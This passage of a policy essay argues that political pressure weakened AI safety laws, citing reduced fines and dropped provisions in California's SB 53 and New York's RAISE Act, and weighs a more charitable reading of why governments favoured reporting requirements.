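Political pressure is clearest in what legislators removed. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists late changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal use from the public. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped the ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also left out independent audits and lowered the fines. The federal exemption for open weights is another example of political pressure, because American officials can enforce rules against Meta, which has released open weights, as easily as against OpenAI.

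A more charitable reading is that governments began by requiring reports because the evidence was thin, which is roughly in line with the weak form of precaution. That would explain the lack of licences and bans. It does not explain why a developer must report a substantial upgrade to a hosted model but perhaps not the publication of its weights, since both reports would take about the same amount of work to write.
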